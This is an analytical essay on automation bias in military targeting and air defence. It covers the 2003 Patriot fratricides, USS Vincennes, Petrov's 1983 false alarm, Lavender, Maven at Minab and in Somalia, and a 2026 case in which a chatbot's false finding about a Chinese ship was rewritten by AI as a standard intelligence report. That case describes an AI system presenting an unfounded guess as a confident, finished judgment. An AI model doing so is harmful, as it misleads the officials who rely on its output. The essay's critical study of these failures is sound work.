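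The balance has also shifted since July, when Shuker and Milburn wrote that Iran was dictating the terms of peace. According to a later assessment by the Soufan Center, a US research group, reported in Lebanon24's *إيران أمام معضلة خطيرة*, US naval protection had restored oil exports through the strait to about 80% of their pre-war level by November, while an American blockade still restricted Iran's exports. Iranian attacks on ships continued, and the regime remained united. The United States regained some leverage through months of escorting ships and blockading Iran, which depend more on endurance than on quick decisions.

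### Would a slower force have lost more?

Supporters of speed can reply that even if the fast campaign did not win the war, a slower one would have gone worse for the United States and its partners. The best evidence for this is in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs 2026), which reports that Iranian launch rates fell by about 90% within the first 100 hours and stayed low. Klare reports that US officials credit Maven's speed with disabling Iranian forces and preventing them from recovering.

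An invented example shows how much an early fall in launches could matter. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles on the first day. If strikes halve the number each day, it fires about 200 in the whole war, compared with about 400 if they cut it by a quarter each day. Defences that stop 90% of the missiles would let through about 20 in the faster campaign and 40 in the slower one. Defenders would also use half as many interceptors in the faster campaign, which matters because the war with Iran seriously depleted US stocks. Heinrichs reports a fall that works out at about 42% a day, close to the faster campaign's 50%.

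This is a good argument for striking an enemy's launchers early and hard, but a weaker one for AI. During those 100 hours US forces were still working largely from targets they had chosen before the war, and they had surprise and far stronger air power. A staff with older software and the same list might have achieved much of the same fall. To find out how much, the Pentagon would have to compare Maven's plans with what its planners could have produced in the same hours without Maven.

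The case for matching an adversary's pace may be stronger in a war between equals. Iran could not have matched the United States in the air however fast it made decisions, so the 2026 campaign is a poor guide to a war with China. In that war, a few minutes might decide which side loses its aircraft on the ground, but both sides would also face the risk of escalation that appeared in RAND's game. War on the Rocks calls the case for matching an adversary's pace "not necessarily wrong" but incomplete, because a force that gives up human oversight to keep pace may lose the trust of its allies and its own public.

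## What happened when air defence and early warning crews had to judge a machine's output?

Armed forces automated air defence decades before headquarters had AI. Air defence accidents show that crews can err by trusting a machine too much or by misreading its output. In 2003 US Army crews accepted false missile tracks and shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the crew of a US Navy cruiser misread correct data and shot down an airliner. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly judged that his computer's warning of a nuclear attack was false.

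| Incident | What the machine reported | What was there | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 2003 | A missile attacking the battery's radar | A British aircraft | Fired |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | An American aircraft | Readied the launchers, which then fired automatically |
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | An aircraft climbing | An airliner climbing | Reported an attacker descending, then fired |
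| Soviet alarm, September 1983 | Five missiles from the United States | No missiles | Reported a false alarm |

### The British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by how it moves and whether it answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). An operator must authorise Patriot to fire in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

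On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

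Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its programmed criteria were very broad. They covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado fit them as it descended to land. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had little information that could have exposed the mistake. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry used "autonomously" to describe this isolation, not to suggest that Patriot fired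 without a human decision.

Training made the Patriot crew less likely to wait. The Ministry of Defence states that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that they practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the symbol had been right.

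The inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire, the training and the planning of air routes. It found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command blamed the failed IFF and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew made a commission error, since they fired because of a wrong classification, but the case is a weak example of automation bias because their only check, the IFF query, seemed to confirm the computer's classification.

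### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

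On 2 April, the Patriot system showed a ballistic missile over central Iraq. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Hawley says there was no ballistic missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. A Patriot missile launched, found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 with its own seeker, and killed him.

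The tactical director therefore made two mistakes. He believed a false track, and he misunderstood what Patriot would do next. An officer who doubted the track could still have made the second mistake by readying the launchers while he investigated. The standby arrangement was meant to give people more control, but it relied on everyone remembering which mode the system was in.

According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command gave a different account. It found that one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command centre, which then designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered a launch.

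Matching reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two batteries mistakes one aircraft in 100 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one aircraft in 10,000. If the same interference always fools both radars, both will be wrong about one in 100, and the second report adds nothing. Agreement among staff officers who all rely on one program is weak evidence for the same reason.

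The crews already had reason to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, recounts in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that he saw false missiles repeatedly appear on its radars in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report said that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

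Unnamed sources told Riggs that the track on 2 April looked different from the earlier false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the position of Echo Battery, which fired the missiles. The operators could have opened a display of the target's speed, which would have helped them tell an aircraft from a missile, but the launchers fired before they did.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery was tracking a second F/A-18 when its symbol also changed to that of a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say the officers there had orders to launch but stopped to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were further from the front and had more time. The next day, Echo Battery saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command post. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back.

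These reports suggest that Patriot crews knew their machine could be wrong. Riggs describes hundreds of false missile tracks, and Hawley counts only 11 engagements, so crews must have rejected most of the false tracks. Soldiers who know that a system often fails can still follow it when they have only seconds to act and the screen shows a missile heading for them.

It is unclear who deserved the blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment unfair hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, which is consistent with the board's recommendation if a superior rejected it. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement over whether the track was the jet or a ghost may never be settled.

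### Why Patriot crews were so exposed to error

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified three general failings. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting.

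The last of these failings was so dangerous because coalition sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. According to the panel, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days of war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

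Patriot's record looks much better measured by sorties than by engagements. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but these were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are right, and that depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying as well as on the quality of the software.

Distrusting Patriot would also have been dangerous. The Defense Science Board judged that it had certainly or probably stopped all nine Iraqi missiles, none of which caused damage or casualties, and commanders feared that some might carry chemical warheads. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic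 missiles, so it is unknown how many deaths the restriction might have caused.

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Its designers adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly everything incoming would be hostile. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded skies. Hawley's early studies advised against using automatic mode for ordinary air threats, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles left operators too little time to control each engagement themselves. Hawley writes that after the war the Army was so pleased with Patriot's performance that it grew complacent, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

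In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that people have difficulty supervising automated air defences, but he could not persuade the Army's system and training developers to be cautious. Instead, he says, the Army cut crew training and staffed the system with less experienced people. A 2003 Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

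In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. In the email that started the work, he asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

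Hawley is partly assessing his own forecast, and he is the source for the story that a member of the Army's investigating team told him the 1992 paper had predicted everything. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. Hawley thinks automation is necessary against a large missile attack, in which operators who trusted Patriot too little could be overwhelmed.

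### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a Navy system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides missiles to them. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an Iranian fighter might in an attack.

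The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The captain had a little under four minutes between first seeing it as a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the US military's investigation. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for CSET, adds that intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. The crew also knew that the aircraft had left an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft and was not answering their radio warnings. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight.

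An operator made the threat seem more convincing by reporting a military IFF code. The airliner was sending a civilian code, and the military one probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport, because he had left his equipment pointed there. The equipment may therefore have correctly read a real code, which he attributed to the wrong aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues state that Aegis worked correctly and identified the flight as a civilian aircraft. The second claim is probably overstated. They give "friend, unknown, or hostile" as examples of the labels Aegis could assign automatically, and none of these means an airliner. Aegis provided a height, a speed and an IFF code, and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft these belonged to.

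The display made altitude easy to misread because it showed a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. To tell, an operator had to compare readings several seconds apart. Navy researchers who later studied the incident blamed the display's design and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations. Once someone had announced that the aircraft was descending, colleagues busy with the gunboats were more likely to repeat the report than to check it.

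The mistake was almost the reverse of automation bias, because the crew believed one another over the machine's data. But Aegis might still have shot down the airliner if it had controlled the firing. In its most automatic setting, it fires at whatever meets criteria people set in advance, and an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship might have met them. A better display and one person with the time to read it aloud would have been a more reliable safeguard.

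### Patriot and Aegis compared

The CSET study compares Patriot and Aegis because they work similarly. Both can identify tracks, rank threats and fire without human input, and both let an operator halt an automatic engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services nevertheless developed different habits in using them, with the Army biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

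The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described Patriot training as "rote drills". On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may malfunction and tells crews to gather reports from as many air units as possible. Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine and training can create automation bias or restrain it, although the Vincennes case shows that people trained to be sceptical of a machine can still fail under stress.

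The comparison makes this plausible but is weaker evidence than it looks. The Navy published that manual three years after the Vincennes disaster, perhaps partly in response to it, so the manual cannot show how the ship's crew had been trained. It also says that if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could follow the manual's advice to distrust its equipment and still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed, as the Tornado's had.

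The services also had different jobs. Patriot crews in Iraq had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do. The Army's preference for automation may therefore have been partly a reasonable response to its task rather than a sign of a more trusting culture.

Patriot's history is better evidence that organisations can shape how people use a machine. The Army first told crews to avoid automatic mode, then made it the default after the Gulf War. After 2003 it added checks on decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. The comparison is imperfect because the Army also upgraded the hardware and software over the same years, but the service and the basic system stayed the same while the instructions changed. According to Hawley's later account in *Controlling armed robots*, the Army was slowly backing away from the fully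 automatic mode.

The Navy has also had friendly-fire accidents. On 22 December 2024, a month after CSET published its study, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely. The Navy's preference for human judgement evidently does not prevent every such mistake, though it may make them rarer.

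### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, and soon four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide, because a missile could arrive in about half an hour and Soviet leaders would need most of that time to decide whether to retaliate.

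The political situation made an attack easier to believe. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre notes that President Reagan had announced his missile-defence project that spring, and that Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, including a US congressman. The Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation.

In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the computer. He had learned to expect a first strike with a great many missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it. Other operators had not confirmed the launches, although ground radars could not have detected the missiles until later in their flight. He also said that he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders.

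The number of missiles was probably Petrov's best evidence. Suppose one real first strike in 100 would begin with about five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that. If he had initially thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely, seeing five missiles should have reduced his probability of an attack to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%. But if he had expected the United States to begin by destroying Moscow's leadership with a few missiles, the same five would have looked far more alarming.

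Petrov was much less certain than this calculation implies. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even and called his decision partly a gut feeling. Soviet investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as rocket flames.

Yury Votintsev, a retired Soviet general, also described the alarm publicly in the 1990s. But the account of what Petrov thought comes almost entirely from Petrov, who gave it long after he knew he had been right. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that was not there show that people can sincerely misremember why they made a decision, so Petrov may have remembered his reasons as clearer than they were at the time.

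Nobody can establish whether Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. He had no authority to launch missiles, and Russian officials have since said that retaliation would have required confirmation from several systems. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, but in the tense autumn of 1983 they might also have believed him, so his report still mattered.

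Those radars also made it safer for him to doubt the satellites. If the missiles had been real, the radars would have detected them several minutes later, and the leaders would have lost time but not their only warning. But the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had one minute, which would have run out before anyone else could have told them whether the missile on the screen was real.

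## What happened when AI helped to produce targets and intelligence reports?

Among the known cases in which AI helped to produce targets or intelligence, the clearest example of automation bias is from the spring of 2026, when US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an analyst had passed on a chatbot's false finding about its cargo. Yet officers who review a target list or an intelligence report should find it easier to catch a machine's mistake than a Patriot crew, which may have one minute to judge a warning, because they often have hours or days and can ask colleagues for more evidence.

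The evidence is weaker in three other cases. Staff may have relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, but the claim comes from unnamed officials. Policy explains much of what Israeli officers reportedly did with a program called Lavender. In Somalia, civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but the figures can't show why.

### Lavender in Gaza

In an investigation published in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender estimated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023, and that an officer spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating,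 2026) summarizes the investigation as finding that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for a program that was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a computer system combined intelligence about suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it picked people as targets and how carefully officers checked those targets. The evidence on both points comes from officers +972 did not name and from a military defending its own conduct.

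The officers said the 10% error rate came from a manual check of several hundred marked people. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake. But the error rate depends on how high a score someone needs before the program marks them. Suppose the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 500 mistakes, and the next 10,000 include 2,000. A commander who asks for 20,000 names instead of 10,000 raises the error rate from 5% to 12.5% without changing the program.

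At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Officers were also reportedly checking the wrong thing. An officer who confirms only that the target is a man will notice when the program has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a male teacher with no connection to Hamas, even if the officer spends two minutes on the check instead of 20 seconds.

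This was probably not automation bias. The officers told +972 that about two weeks into the war the army authorised them to adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind it. An officer could follow that policy without believing that the program was usually right, and he would seldom have seen any evidence against its answers. Commanders who knew about the 10% error rate did not overrate the program either. They decided how many wrongful deaths to tolerate in exchange for more targets.

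Policy also affected how many people died when Lavender correctly identified a militant. The officers described a rule that allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes each kill five bystanders, and ten of the strikes are aimed at civilians whom the program marked by mistake. Those strikes would kill 510 civilians. A program that made no mistakes would have prevented ten strikes and saved 60 of those people, but the other 450 would still have died.

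### The report about a Chinese ship

Unlike the Israeli officers, who reportedly knew that a program had picked their targets, the American officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know that their intelligence came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the incident.

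US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied the original intelligence, which concerned the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst next had AI rewrite this finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to The Indian Express, citing CNN, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake.

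The second use of AI made the first harder to notice. A colleague who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen knows what it is and may ask where it came from. A standard report looks familiar to officers, and Ynet describes it as the kind of document that decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Its readers would normally assume that an analyst had read the sources and chosen each word to fit the strength of the evidence. In this case, AI had supplied the finding and then rewritten it as a finished report, which made a guess look like a considered judgement without adding any evidence.

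The officers who prepared the boarding therefore don't appear to have shown automation bias. They seem to have trusted the report as they would any colleague's work, and to have learned about the chatbot only when someone examined the report. Training them to distrust machines would not have helped much, because they didn't know a machine was involved.

The analyst is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while The Indian Express attributes it to the chatbot. Both are fair, since the analyst adopted the chatbot's answer and sent it out. The accounts also differ on who chose the evidence. The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave the chatbot the mix of public and secret material. If so, the analyst had probably seen some of it and could have compared it with the answer. Hindustan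 Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public sources with secret ones held by the government. If the chatbot did the searching, the analyst may never have read the intercepts it used.

Keating writes that the incident "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias, though he acknowledges that CNN's story doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI. If the manifest listed farm machinery and the analyst read it, sending the report was clearly a commission error. If it listed something ambiguous, such as pumps used in both ordinary factories and nuclear plants, a careful analyst without a chatbot might have reached the same conclusion.

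The late check makes it more likely that this was a commission error. The Indian Express reports that more experienced analysts examined the underlying information and caught the mistake. If so, evidence against the chatbot's answer was available to anyone who looked, even with aircraft already in the air. Nobody has explained why the analysts checked. The check may have been a routine step before any boarding, in which case a safeguard worked later than it should have. But if one officer happened to be suspicious, a different officer might have let the operation go ahead.

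Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers have always briefed conclusions without asking where the data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. According to Ynet, several intelligence veterans told CNN that the technology also puts analysts under pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to it may check less. One source said that similar false findings had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Without counts of the false reports produced with and without chatbots, it is impossible to say whether chatbots have made intelligence less reliable.

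CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check one source's claim that the report was "entirely false". The claim that the report "almost started a war" is also one source's opinion, and a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. It is unknown whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", which suggests they would make similar mistakes. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to CNN's questions.

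### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound of Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. In early April, the city's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). More boys than girls died, although early reports often described a girls' school.

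Other counts differ somewhat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March, and Military Times gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Bloomberg later counted 123 children. Drop Site News reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and also counted at least 156, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. It is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security, and NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found US forces responsible. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

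### Why the school was on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces charged with protecting the regime. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence had separated the building from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also had a website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which collects information on foreign armed forces, still coded the location as a military target.

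Some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they logged their remarks in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. US intelligence therefore held the correction for almost seven years without passing it to the people who chose targets. The Decoder reports that the agency's move from the main database to a newer one had fallen behind schedule.

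NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because an image from 2019 should have shown what was visible in 2018. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or the officials saw the building and did not recognise it as a school.

In March, officials mainly blamed people for the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said humans had made the mistake. Gizmodo reported that anonymous officials had told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Lawfare argued that the problem lay with the Defense Department, whether or not AI was part of the kill chain. These accounts were right that people made the original error, by classifying the site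 as military and then failing to correct the entry. No published account describes image-recognition software mistaking the school for a barracks.

### Did staff rely too much on Maven?

Bad data at the start doesn't rule out automation bias later. In September, Bloomberg published the first detailed evidence of the bias, after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials, all anonymous. The uncorrected entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

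It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

If the officials are right, this was an omission error. An officer who thinks that Maven checks for old intelligence will assume that the Minab entry is up to date if there is no warning beside it. He can make this mistake without believing that the software is infallible. Like the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to ready without realising that they would fire at once, he misunderstands what his system does.

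But the officials spoke only of "some" personnel at the command, and no published account shows that these included the people who approved the strike on the school, or that anyone knew about the school and followed Maven anyway. The 2019 remarks were in another system, and recent images would have helped only someone who opened them. A person who never looked would have shown at most the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. There are fairly good grounds to suspect automation bias at Minab, but nobody has shown it.

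Haste and a lack of staff could explain the same failure. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. Assessing a proposed target list used to take hours, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped to cut much of that work to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the strike, and the rules did not require such a review.

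Defense One concludes from the strike that Maven lets staff move from generating targets to selecting them faster than people can validate each step. This may be true, but the staff did not have to work at that pace. The United States chose when to start the war, and the school had been in its database for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan.

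A basic check would have taken little staff time. If one person needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. US doctrine already has an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the LA Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, Central Command did review targets before operations against Iran, but it is unclear whether this included vetting.

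Staff who expected AI to notice the school may also have expected too much of it. In November Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, published tests of models from eight companies. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that many of the models regularly classified the Minab school as a military objective, even from satellite images as recent as 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so more often than any other model. Anthropic replied that the tests assessed image recognition rather than the model's competence in any real military operation. Vals used hypothetical cases and did not test Maven, so its results can't show what Maven would have done with a recent image in February.

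A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. NDTV reports that the mission also found that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". That finding would be equally serious if the staff had trusted a colleague instead of Maven, because it concerns the missing verification.

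The Pentagon's investigation could answer more questions about Maven. Officials familiar with it say it has been nearly complete for months and lists over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery as contributing factors. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

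### Early Maven in Somalia

The Minab investigation concerns a single strike. Researchers need to compare many strikes to find out whether AI changes how many civilians a force kills. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) attempts this for Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition at an airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. It compares the alleged US strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before that introduction with those in the two years after.

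The first three rows of this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version Shabibi published in The Intercept. The last row is the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
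| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven might have increased the number of strikes by finding more targets, but an order to attack more often might also have increased it.

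The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to slightly more than one in five (about 31 of 153), but this change could be due to chance. If each strike is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

Looser rules are another likely cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. Even without AI, a force that no longer has to meet that standard will probably strike more often and kill more civilians per strike, which is the pattern in the table.

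It is also unknown how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. According to Kraus, special operators there disconnected the first version, so some of the later strikes may have taken place without it. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven. According to Airwars, the US military did not say publicly that Maven had helped with particular strikes until February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The Intercept's version acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

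The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. The headline of the Intercept version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events but suggests that one caused the other. His narrower claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm and made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say. The figures are consistent with that claim, but they don't rule out a benefit, since Maven could have prevented some of the deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused.

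A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules. Without access to secret records, researchers could look for a country where the rules loosened similarly but US forces had no Maven. If deaths per strike also rose by about a third there, as they did in Somalia, Maven probably made little difference.

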